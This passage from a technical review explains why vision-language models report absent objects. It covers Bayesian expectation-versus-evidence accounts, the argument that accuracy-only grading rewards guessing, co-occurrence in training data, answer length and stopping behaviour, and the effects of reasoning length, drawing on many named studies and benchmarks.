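CHAIR and POPE measure how often a model reports absent objects, but not why it does so. One explanation is that a model combines what it expects in a scene with what it can make out in the picture, and names an absent object when the expectation is strong and the picture is unclear. The idea comes from research on human vision. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) credits the early vision scientists Helmholtz and Gregory with showing that people combine what reaches the eye with knowledge stored in memory.

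Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the idea precise:

odds of a fork after looking = odds of a fork before looking × P(picture | fork) / P(picture | no fork)

Suppose 80% of the training scenes that include a plate also include a fork. When the model sees a plate, the odds of a fork are then 4 to 1 before it considers the area beside the plate. That area is blurred, and its appearance is twice as likely without a fork as with one. This halves the odds to 2 to 1, so the model should still give a fork a probability of 67%, even though the image is evidence against it. If the model names whatever it considers more likely than not, it will name a fork. A sharp view of bare tablecloth might be 100 times as likely without a fork as with one, which would reduce the probability to about 4%.

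The guess is reasonable. If forks accompany plates as often in new pictures as in training, it will be right two times out of three. But the absent-object questions in POPE's adversarial version are all about objects that commonly appear with those in the picture, so guessing from co-occurrence always gives the wrong answer to them.

The account simplifies what a decoder does, because a decoder predicts the next word, not whether an object is present.

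### Do models weigh expectation against evidence?

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition. In the fork example, 1.386 for the expectation minus 0.693 for the blur leaves 0.693. If models work this way, a blurred picture should matter about as much whether the expectation is strong or weak.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested the addition with 2,765 questions, each paired with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. In one, the passage describes an overcast grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. They blurred the pictures, randomly replaced words in the passages, and measured how strongly four small models preferred each answer. They also measured each model's preference with only the picture, only the passage, and neither. They fitted a formula that adds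 these contributions, using cases with at most one source degraded, then used it to predict new cases with both degraded.

The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 45% to 61%. The formula needed separate weights for pictures and text, which is why the title calls the models biased. Letting each source change the effect of the other made almost no difference. The result supports the additive formula, but the competing information was a passage given to the model, not an expectation from training.

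*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested the effect of expectations from training with odd images, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. It kept only images for which the model preferred the expected answer when it had no image. With clean images, eleven freely downloadable models preferred the answer that matched the image in 64% to 82% of cases. A clearer image and a weaker expectation each made this more likely in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3-12B, the effect of expectation was too uncertain to confirm. The two effects added up on the log-odds scale in most of the tests, as the account predicts. Clearer images also helped three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

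However, blur and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer the model gave. This fit looks far worse than the one Barua and colleagues found, but the studies measured evidence differently. Barua and colleagues measured how much information each model got from each picture. Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur, which is a crude substitute because the same blur can hide a ring and leave an elephant recognisable. The odds account therefore seems to describe fairly well how models combine information, but it can't predict from blur alone which pictures a model will get wrong. Mistakes such as calling an eagle a parrot also involve misidentifying an object in the picture rather than inventing one.

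### How training produces guesses

The odds account assumes that the model guesses but doesn't explain why. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training produces models that guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

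Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They compare writing a correct answer with an apparently easier task, which is to classify a given answer as valid or wrong. Any language model can do this second task if we accept every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. The test mixes valid answers and randomly chosen wrong ones in equal parts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

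generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and their real share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

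The example of someone's birthday shows where the 2 comes from. The 364 wrong dates together make up half of the classification test, so each has a weight of 1/728. The classifier accepts any date to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. Each wrong date it accepts therefore adds 1/728 to the classification error and at least twice that, 1/364, to the generation error. Valid answers that the classifier rejects need a separate step, which uses δ. If the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", a well-calibrated model that misclassifies 20% of birthday claims must give wrong dates at least 39% of the time.

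A model can learn to give wrong answers even if its training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read. In a simplified setting, the share of wrong answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

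None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and later training can move a model in that direction.

### How grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do so because most tests score an answer as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". If p is the model's chance of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

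p − (1 − p) × L

while abstaining scores zero. When errors cost nothing, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. For the fork, with p at 67%, naming it earns 0.67 points on average. If an error costs 1 point, naming the fork still earns 0.33. At 2 points it breaks even, and at 3 points it loses 0.33, so the model should leave the fork out. In general a model should answer only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

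Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. Under instructions that gave no credit for abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%.

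In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have a reason not to adopt the method. This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward guessing over abstaining, but it doesn't show how much that reward has shaped the models people use.

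Differences between models suggest that guessing depends on training. AA-Omniscience is a text-only test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest recorded accuracy on the test, 57%, when the model came out in April 2026, but it guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The same calculation on the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues gives about 97% for o4-mini but only 25% for GPT-5-mini.

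o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had similar accuracy, so the gap is hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge. Training is the most likely reason, though the comparison can't isolate any one cause. Neither test contains images, so a model that readily admits it doesn't know a date might still report a fork beside a plate when the image shows no fork.

### Which parts carry over to images

The classification theorem allows any kind of prompt, including one that contains a picture. The 2025 version mentions "multimodal inputs" in passing, and the *Nature* version notes that a sequence of tokens can represent an image. But the worked examples and experiments all use text, and the theorem is less informative about pictures than about facts such as people's birthdays.

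The question "Is there a fork in the image?" has one right answer and one wrong one, so the correction for the number of valid answers equals 1 and cancels the whole bound. A separate theorem for multiple-choice questions still applies, but with two options it implies only that the error rate is at least that of the best classifier of the same type, without the doubling. For free descriptions, the correction might not be small, because any photograph has a great many true descriptions as well as false ones.

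Counting facts that appear once doesn't carry over directly either, because a model has to learn whether there is a fork on a particular plate from the picture, not from its training data. Kalai and colleagues discuss a closer case, in which models miscount the letters in a word because they receive tokens instead of letters. Similarly, if an encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a plate with a fork and a plate without one, the decoder has little information to tell them apart.

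The grading argument carries over more easily, since it depends only on the chance of being right and the scoring rule. POPE rewards guessing because it gives no credit for "I can't tell", while CHAIR discourages guessing because it doesn't penalize omissions. Whether developers have trained vision-language models to guess therefore depends partly on which scores they tried to improve. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit, but none of them tests image description.

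### Expectations from the training data

If expectations come from training, the absent objects that models name should be ones that often appear with the real objects in the training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* tested this on four models from 2023. Between 42% and 55% of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in COCO, the source of most of their training descriptions. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. COCO has 80 kinds of object, so if the errors were random, each share would be only about an eighth.

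Later counts are consistent with this. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) found that 68% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated were among the five that most often appear with an object it had named correctly, and 26% were the single most frequent. It also reports that 98% co-occurred with a correct object, but this means little because nearly any two common objects appear together somewhere. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) looked only at co-occurrence with objects named earlier in the same description. In two models, 20% and 16% of the hallucinated objects were the object that most often appears with one of these.

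*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) also reports higher co-occurrence scores for captions with hallucinations. However, its score is a sum over all the hallucinated objects in a caption, so it rises with their number even if each one is only loosely connected to the scene.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) seems to contradict this. It asked models to label several specified objects in a picture, and found fewer hallucinations for types of object that were common in training. The two findings are probably compatible, because a model that has seen thousands of chairs should be better at recognising a real chair, and also quicker to assume there is one when it can't tell.

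All of these counts are correlations, and faulty labels may inflate them, because annotators are most likely to overlook common things like people and chairs. Li and colleagues, who made the POPEv2 test with blacked-out objects, tie the errors more closely to training. They report that models more often claimed a masked object was present when they had been trained on the photograph. A model that had learned a photograph with a caption mentioning a laptop might well say the laptop was there even after it was masked.

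### Captions with too much detail

Even accurate captions can teach a model to guess. Suppose people write captions for full-size photographs, but the encoder works with small copies in which a fork beside a plate is just a smudge. If two thirds of the captions for images with such a smudge mention a fork, the decoder makes the best predictions by giving "fork" a probability of 67% for all of those images, so it learns to name forks it can't make out.

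*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, suggests that this happens in practice. When the LLaVA team raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels, hallucination fell significantly, even though the training descriptions still contained the small number of errors that researchers had suspected of causing it. The team concluded that a model learns to hallucinate when enough of its training data describes details too fine for it to discern.

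*HallE-Control* (2023) also found less hallucination at higher resolution. It found more hallucination when the model trained on more instruction data, some of which described objects that the encoder might have missed. Such descriptions were likely because, as *Less is More* (2024) explains, developers combined details from several annotators or specialised vision programs and had a language model rewrite them as long paragraphs. These paragraphs could contain more detail than any one system would get from the image, and training on them made models less likely to stop writing.

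The resolution experiments can be interpreted in two ways, because sharper input helps the model learn which captions match which pictures during training and also helps it see the test picture. Retraining on corrected captions at a fixed resolution is a better way to separate the two effects.

### Too few examples of "no"

Captions describe what is in a picture and seldom mention what is missing, so models train on few examples of saying that an object is absent. If 95% of the "Is there…?" questions in a training set had the answer "yes", a model would start with odds of 19 to 1 in favor of "yes" and need strong visual evidence to answer "no". This would help explain why several early models answered "yes" to almost every question on POPE.

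*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested ten models on questions whose right answer was a word like "none". All ten scored below 10%. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) that newer models often did no better than chance at tasks such as choosing the right caption when some captions mentioned what was absent. They trained versions of CLIP, a widely used system for matching images with text, on millions of captions containing negation, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 28%. This is direct evidence that the training data limited this skill, although choosing a caption that says "no fork" is a different task from describing an image without inventing a fork.

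Rewards for detail may also encourage guessing, but there is less evidence for this. The scoring guide for WildBench, a test that uses real conversations, gives 5 or 6 out of 10 to a fair answer that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" could get the lower score, and that language models used as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers. For image descriptions, the nearest equivalent is the 2018 finding that training captioning programs for a higher CIDEr score often made them name more absent objects.

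### Or does the model simply see badly?

The main rival explanation is that the vision encoder gives the decoder poor information. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) tested this by degrading the visual features in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each kind of degradation lowered the model's POPE accuracy, and a stronger encoder raised it. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that language biases can't be the whole cause.

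These results show that poor vision contributes, but the odds account predicts them too, because a model with weaker visual evidence relies more on expectation. Poor vision alone doesn't explain why models name the particular objects they do. A model that just couldn't make out the things on a table should mostly confuse objects that look alike, such as a fork and a spoon. Yet THRONE found that most absent objects in descriptions were inventions rather than confusions of this kind, and the co-occurrence counts show that many of them usually appear with the real objects. The 2018 programs that hallucinated most also tended to make the same errors as a model working from text alone.

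Some errors occur even though the model has enough visual information to avoid them. *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's encoder, used without the decoder, could often tell whether an object was present in cases that the full model got wrong. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 descriptions and then asked it whether each object it had named was in the picture. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and separate object detectors tended to agree with those answers. The picture was the same both times, but the text was different, which changed the language prior.

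The odd images give a similar result. Vankadaru and DuTell sharpened the unexpected object, such as the eagle on the pirate's shoulder, or increased its contrast. This should have helped if poor vision were the only problem, but none of the nine models they tested gave the answer that matched the image noticeably more often. Blurring the object did make the expected answer more likely, so unclear images add to these errors, but many remain when the image is clear.

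## Experiments on long answers and questions that need several abilities

A long description is more likely than a short one to mention an absent object, even if the model is equally accurate throughout. Suppose 5% of the objects a model mentions are absent and its errors are independent. The chance that an answer with n mentions includes at least one absent object is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each object mention has an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that an answer contains at least one hallucination is 19% with four mentions and 64% with twenty. CHAIRₛ and AMBER's Hal measure the share of answers with at least one hallucination, so they rise as answers get longer and mention more objects, even when CHAIRᵢ, the error rate per mention, stays at 5%.

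*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B with greedy decoding mentioned an absent object in 38.8% of its captions, although only 9.2% of its object mentions were wrong. If a caption mentioned five objects and each mention independently had a 9.2% chance of being wrong, the caption would have a 38% chance of containing at least one error.

A more accurate model can look worse on a per-answer score if it names more objects, as AMBER's figures for GPT-4V and Qwen-VL showed. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports another case on AMBER. On average, 6.6% of the objects in a Qwen2-VL answer were absent from the image, against 11.2% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. But slightly more of Qwen2-VL's answers named an absent object (50% against 48%), and it covered far more of the objects listed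 for the images (72% against 50%).

### Whether the error rate per mention rises

Some of the experiments that seem to show models becoming less accurate as they write show only that more mentions give more chances for error. Wang and colleagues cut AMBER answers off at different lengths and scored what was left. Longer excerpts covered more of the objects in the image, but more of them also mentioned an object that wasn't there. This is a trade-off for anyone choosing how long an answer should be, but the share of answers with an absent object would rise with length even if the error rate per mention stayed constant.

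The same problem affects experiments that limit the number of tokens. In *Revis* (2026), 14% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions mentioned an absent object with a limit of 64 tokens, and 31% did with a limit of 512. If the longer captions mentioned about two and a half times as many objects, a constant error rate per object would explain the whole increase. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B also rose with the limit. They suggest that the model neglects the image as text makes up more of its input.

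Varying the token limit measures only how many errors come after the cutoff, not whether asking for a short answer reduces errors. The limit isn't part of the model's input, so with greedy decoding the first 64 tokens are the same whether the limit is 64 or 512.

Better evidence comes from where in an answer the absent objects appear. Researchers measure this with a position score:

position score = (position of the object's word in the answer) / (length of the answer)

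A fork mentioned at the 80th word of a 100-word description has a position score of 0.8. Absent objects tend to have higher scores than real ones, so the error rate per mention seems to rise within an answer. If the rate were constant, absent and real objects would have the same spread of scores. Wang and colleagues found absent objects mostly in the middle and later parts of answers from four of the better models in their study. In the three models that Zheng and colleagues studied, a randomly chosen absent object had a higher position score than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time. The Princeton study of six models, described earlier, found 80% for a similar comparison.

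The position score is relative, so the last object in a 20-word answer and the last in a 200-word answer both score close to 1. The score therefore can't show whether long answers have a higher error rate overall, which requires comparing answers of different lengths. In the 2023 POPE paper, the wording that made LLaVA write longer captions also raised its CHAIRᵢ. *Less is More* reports a similar difference after training LLaVA-1.5-7B to stop sooner. Its captions became 24% shorter and the share of wrong mentions fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, while coverage fell only from 77% to 74%. If the captions named each object only once, about three in five of the mentions that disappeared were of absent objects.

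Models probably describe large objects in the middle of the picture first and leave small or distant ones until later, so the later objects may be harder to recognise wherever they come in the text. Annotators are also more likely to have overlooked small background objects, so some of the objects labelled absent near the end of a description are probably in the picture.

### Running out of things to describe

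Zheng and colleagues argue that a model makes more errors late in an answer because of what it has already written and how little it has left to describe, not because of the answer's length itself. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, by default on 500 COCO photographs.

They first tried giving the models less to describe. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. They used only 50 photographs because they had to relabel the cropped pictures by hand. In another experiment, they kept the whole picture but put two true sentences about it in the request and asked for other details. Both changes made the models mention absent objects earlier in their answers.

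In a follow-up experiment, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of true sentences about the picture in the request from none to two. They added filler so that every request had four sentences and roughly the same length. The more true description a request contained, the earlier the model mentioned absent objects. This is what we would expect if the model first describes what it recognises and then starts guessing. It is hard to explain if errors just build up with every word the model writes.

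Zheng and colleagues suggest two pressures that could make a model guess. The first is the pressure to be complete. A detailed description should cover the picture and read like a finished text, so a model that has run out of objects it can recognise may add plausible ones. For example, after mentioning the plate, the broccoli and the table, it might add a fork.

The second pressure is coherence. Each new sentence should fit with the previous ones without repeating them, so the model has to keep attending to the parts of the picture it has been describing while also finding something new to describe. Zheng and colleagues think these demands conflict and scatter the model's attention. They compared the patterns of attention over the image when a model wrote different object words in the same answer, and found that the patterns for two absent objects were more alike than those for two real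 objects. That makes sense if the model attends to the relevant region for a real object but spreads its attention in much the same diffuse way for absent ones.

They then used this similarity to detect errors. When a model finished its answer, they replaced the end marker with "There is also", which made the model name one more object, often an absent one. They treated earlier objects with a similar attention pattern as suspect. This method ranked absent objects as more suspect than real ones 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. It did better than position alone in all three models, so absent objects differ from real ones in more than position.

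#### The same inventions under different requests

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave each model five differently worded requests about the same photograph. On average, about 70% of the mentions of absent objects were of objects that the model named in at least two of its five answers. If errors came mainly from random drift in a long text, different wordings should more often have led to different objects.

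The 70% figure counts mentions, not distinct objects. Suppose a model invents a fork in response to all five requests, a knife in response to two, and a cup, a napkin and a chair in response to one each. Recurring objects then make up seven of the ten mentions but only two of the five distinct objects.

Recurrence is also weak evidence for the completeness account, because other causes would produce it too. If the model mistakes a spoon handle for a fork, it will do so under every request. A real object that the annotators missed will also count as a hallucination every time the model mentions it. The result does suggest that many of these errors depend on the particular picture.

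The experiments that moved errors forward also have a simpler explanation. When a request already mentions the plate and the broccoli and asks for other details, the model has to start with harder objects. It would then mention absent objects earlier even without any pressure to be complete. Cropping might also turn a reasonable inference into an error. If the crop removes a dog but leaves its lead, a model that mentions the dog is wrong about the cropped image. A lower position score means that errors come earlier, but not necessarily that there are more of them.

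Still, Zheng and colleagues are probably right that length alone isn't the cause, because some methods reduce errors without shortening answers. Their method predicts which objects the model is likely to invent and makes it less likely to mention them. With greedy decoding, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 52% to 42%, while average length and coverage hardly changed. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports a much larger reduction on another test, Object HalBench, where the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with hallucinations fell from 46.3% to 5.1%. With the same training, Qwen3-VL's share fell to 4.1%. The paper also reports that answers stay about as long as the original model's.

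### Snowballing errors

Another explanation for late errors is snowballing, in which one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, a model that invents a fork may then invent a knife. Wang and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the late errors in AMBER but didn't test it. One way to test it is to correct the model's earlier answers and see whether its later ones improve.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares asking a model about objects one at a time with asking about them all together, in a test called ROPE. Each photograph has five objects marked with numbered red boxes, and the model must name each one from a list of 50 kinds. The joint questions use a template with blanks for the five names. As the model fills in each blank, the earlier blanks contain its own answers in one version and the correct answers in another.

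The following results are for sets of five different kinds of object, in photographs from outside the training data:

| Model | One at a time | Five together | Five together, earlier answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 16.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 23.4% | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 30.8% | 14.4% | 17.9% |

Correcting the earlier answers closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between asking about five objects together and asking about them one at a time. Snowballing can therefore explain at most part of the gap, and something else about handling five objects together makes the task harder. The results were less consistent for photographs from the training data, where the 34B model did better on five objects together (34%) than one at a time (19%), and correcting its earlier answers lowered its score to 25%.

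Even correct earlier answers can mislead a model. The researchers marked four objects of one kind and then one of another, such as four apples and an orange, and supplied the correct names for the first four. The LLaVA models then got the fifth object wrong almost every time, nearly always by repeating the name of the first four. They named the odd object correctly about 23% of the time when asked about it alone and 19% when it came first. Because the earlier answers were all correct, these errors came from the pattern in the text rather than from a snowballing mistake.

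ROPE also complicates the evidence on position, because an object's place among the five made little difference to LLaVA-1.6-13B's errors. The test sets the order of the objects, whereas a model writing a free description chooses its own, so this result fits the idea that late errors in descriptions come partly from leaving the hard objects until last. But a list of five names is much shorter than a paragraph, so ROPE may miss effects that only appear after a hundred words.

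### Stopping too late

A model can also make errors because it keeps writing after it has described everything it can see. The decoder can stop at any step by producing a special end marker instead of another word. *Less is More* argues that training on overly detailed captions makes models less likely to produce this marker, as discussed in the section on training data.

To find out what affects whether the model stops or continues, the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-7B existing image descriptions and measured the probability of the end marker after each sentence. The probability rose as the description went on. Adding noise to the image raised it further, while adding a second, unrelated image or hiding the first 30 tokens of the text lowered it. They concluded that the model compares the text with what it can detect in the image and becomes more likely to stop when the text seems to cover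 it.

Ordinary training can weaken this tendency. Whenever the training caption continues, the model learns to lower the probability of the end marker, even if it has already described everything it can see. *Less is More* left the end marker out of the calculation at those points. The model still learns to stop where the caption stops, but it no longer learns to avoid stopping elsewhere. This training made LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions 24% shorter. Cutting off the end of every answer, or making the end marker more likely throughout, either reduced errors less or lost more of the real objects. So stopping at the right point for each picture seems to matter, not just the length of the caption.

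The researchers also trained an older model, LLaVA-7B, on different selections of captions. They scored each caption by how much it would discourage the model from stopping:

| Training captions | Change in answer length | Wrong mentions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Without the 20% that most discourage stopping | −21% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Without the 20% that least discourage stopping | +74% | 18.9% | 68.6% |
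| Without a random 20% | +19% | 11.8% | 61.9% |

The average length of the training captions changed by less than 6% in each case, so the model wasn't just copying their length. The first three rows fit the theory that discouraging a model from stopping makes it hallucinate more. In the last row, the answers became longer but a smaller share of the mentions were wrong, so longer answers don't always have a higher error rate. The differences are between single training runs and may be partly due to chance.

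Fu and colleagues saw the same tendency to stop when they made examples of bad long descriptions for training. They removed the last two sentences from good descriptions and asked a model to continue. The model usually added little before stopping, so they had to include a hint phrase to keep it writing. A request for a very detailed description might have a similar effect.

Making a picture harder to recognise made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to stop. This fits awkwardly with Zheng's completeness account, in which a model that can recognise less fills the gap with guesses, but both effects can occur. If noise raises the probability of stopping after a sentence from 10% to 20%, for example, the model will still continue four times out of five, with less visual information. *Less is More* measured how likely the model was to stop after given sentences, but not what it would have written next. An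 experiment that measured both in the same answers would help settle the matter.

### Recognising, counting and relating at once

Many questions require more than naming objects. To answer "Does everyone at the table have a fork?", a model has to recognise the people and the forks, count them, locate each fork and match it to a person. It may also have to infer whether a hidden hand is holding one. If each of these five steps were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time. The errors aren't independent, though, because a hallucinated fork also changes the count and the matching.

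Models often do better when a question involves only one step. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) followed the same idea as the LLaVA-1.5 experiment by Sun and colleagues. It turned statements from models' long descriptions into yes-or-no questions and put them to the same models. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a dining table and a potted plant in a living room but then answered "no" when asked about each. The researchers checked 100 answers per model by hand. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that an object was absent, it was right 94% of the time. The figure was 77% for relations between objects and 80% for attributes such as colour and number. These percentages are rough because only 100 answers were split between the categories, but they suggest that the model often has the visual information needed to detect its own errors. Models can also describe an image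 accurately and then give wrong answers to questions about that description.

ROPE shows that models name objects less accurately when they must handle several different kinds at once. In photographs from outside its training data, LLaVA-1.6-13B named 63% of objects correctly when all five were of the same kind but only 8% when all five were different. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80% and 54%, respectively. Scores on objects of the same kind are high partly because a model that gets the first one right can repeat its answer.

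In an example from the same paper, GPT-4V recognised a whisk to the left of a knife when a separate question mentioned a whisk. When it had to name several objects together, it called the whisk a fork, perhaps because forks usually accompany knives. Nearly all errors in ROPE are, like this one, wrong names for real objects, because there is always something inside the box. The test therefore measures misidentification more than the invention of objects.

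Joint questions are harder for some models than for others. GPT-4o got 54% of mixed objects right whether it was asked about them together or one at a time. Some weaker models scored close to zero because they couldn't follow the answer format or repeated the list of options. For these models, ROPE measures the ability to follow instructions as much as vision.

The difficulty may come partly from how models process images. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models on more objects and longer chains of visual steps than they had seen in training. Models that did well on familiar cases failed on the larger ones. The paper attributes these failures to shortcuts that models learn when they process the whole image at once. Models that examined small areas one after another did better. Three of the four tasks were artificial, so it's unclear how far these results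 apply to ordinary photographs.

#### Checking and continuing long texts

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can recognise errors in long texts in *LongHalQA*. They had GPT-4V write about photographs with complex scenes, then checked its text with software and by hand. Of its 500 long descriptions, 394 (79%) had at least one of 12 types of error, including wrong colours, numbers, locations and relations. A description with 30 independent statements would have the same chance of containing an error if each statement had a 5% chance of being wrong.

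From this material they made 6,485 questions. Some ask whether a text matches the picture, and each text with an error has only one. The short texts describe a single object in 14 words on average, and the long ones describe the whole picture in 130. There are also conversations averaging 189 words. The table shows how often four of the ten models judged the two kinds of description correctly, and how often they said that a long description matched:

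| Model | Short texts | Long texts | "Yes" answers, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.5% | 37.1% | 99.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 68.6% | 38.3% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.6% | 40.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 37.9% | 97.0% |

Only 36.7% of the long descriptions matched, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got that score. These models scored hardly any higher. If they had checked each statement separately and sometimes raised a false alarm, they would have answered "no" more often as the texts got longer. Instead, they answered "no" less often, so they probably judged the text by its general impression.

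Qiu and colleagues say that errors of existence, attributes and colour are easier for these models to detect than errors of counting or relations, but their figures don't clearly support this. Of the six models for which they give results by error type, four did better on relations than on existence. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, got 44% on relations and 33% on existence. The results on relations are less certain, though, because they come from far fewer questions.

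In the other LongHalQA questions, the model is given the beginning of a text and must choose an accurate continuation from four options. Qwen2-VL-72B chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o 56.2%. When Qiu and colleagues had nine of the models write their own continuations for a sample of the questions, the ranking was similar. But GPT-4V wrote the beginning of each text, so the test doesn't show how errors develop in a model's own writing. The long texts also contain more statements, cover more of the picture and have more kinds of error than the short ones, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of length.

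### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering should help with multi-step questions, because the model can describe the scene, find the relevant objects and check its answer. But it also puts a lot of the model's own text between the picture and the answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse than the originals on five tests of visual perception. In one case a model counted three people where there were four, and in another a model reasoned at length and concluded that an untied shoe was tied.

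Models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, did better than models that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning. The second group also tended to reason at greater length, so the effects of training and length are hard to separate.

Liu and colleagues then changed the length of the reasoning within the same model. They limited the number of tokens, added "Wait" to get the model to continue, or adjusted its internal state to favour longer or shorter reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. It peaked at a longer length for mathematical questions than for perception questions. Leaving the reasoning section empty made the models worse at both.

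The reasoning models perceived images less accurately than the original models, but they did better with a moderate amount of reasoning than with none. So the extra text may not be the main reason for their weaker perception, and the additional training could have damaged it directly. Liu and colleagues note that all the models they tested come from one family and that they didn't retrain any under controlled conditions.

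They also propose a summary score, RH-AUC, which is the area under a curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at different lengths. If Hᵢ and Rᵢ are perception and reasoning accuracy at each tested length, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the lengths are in order of increasing R, then

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

A high RH-AUC means that perception stays accurate at the lengths where reasoning is good, but not necessarily at the model's normal length. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest ordinary perception accuracy, 63.3%, but an RH-AUC of only 0.52. Ocean-R1-7B had the best RH-AUC, 0.63, with a perception accuracy of 62.3%.

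Newer models still have the problem. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) took reasoning written by Qwen3-VL models, kept different proportions of it in the input, and used probe questions to test what the models could still get from the image. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, the largest "Thinking" version got 74% of the probes right with none of the earlier reasoning and 31% with all of it. Accuracy fell less for the "Instruct" versions, which don't reason at length by default. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models, because the model stays the same while the amount of text changes. However, longer reasoning is also more likely to contain a mistaken description of the picture, which the model might then repeat.

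Other results are more favourable to reasoning. In LongHalQA, Qiu and colleagues prompted ten models to reason step by step and check each sentence. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 points for Qwen2-VL-72B, but fell by 3.7 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Nine of the ten got better at choosing an accurate continuation, but only GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B improved noticeably at judging long texts. The prompts also listed possible types of error, so reasoning may not account for all of the gains.

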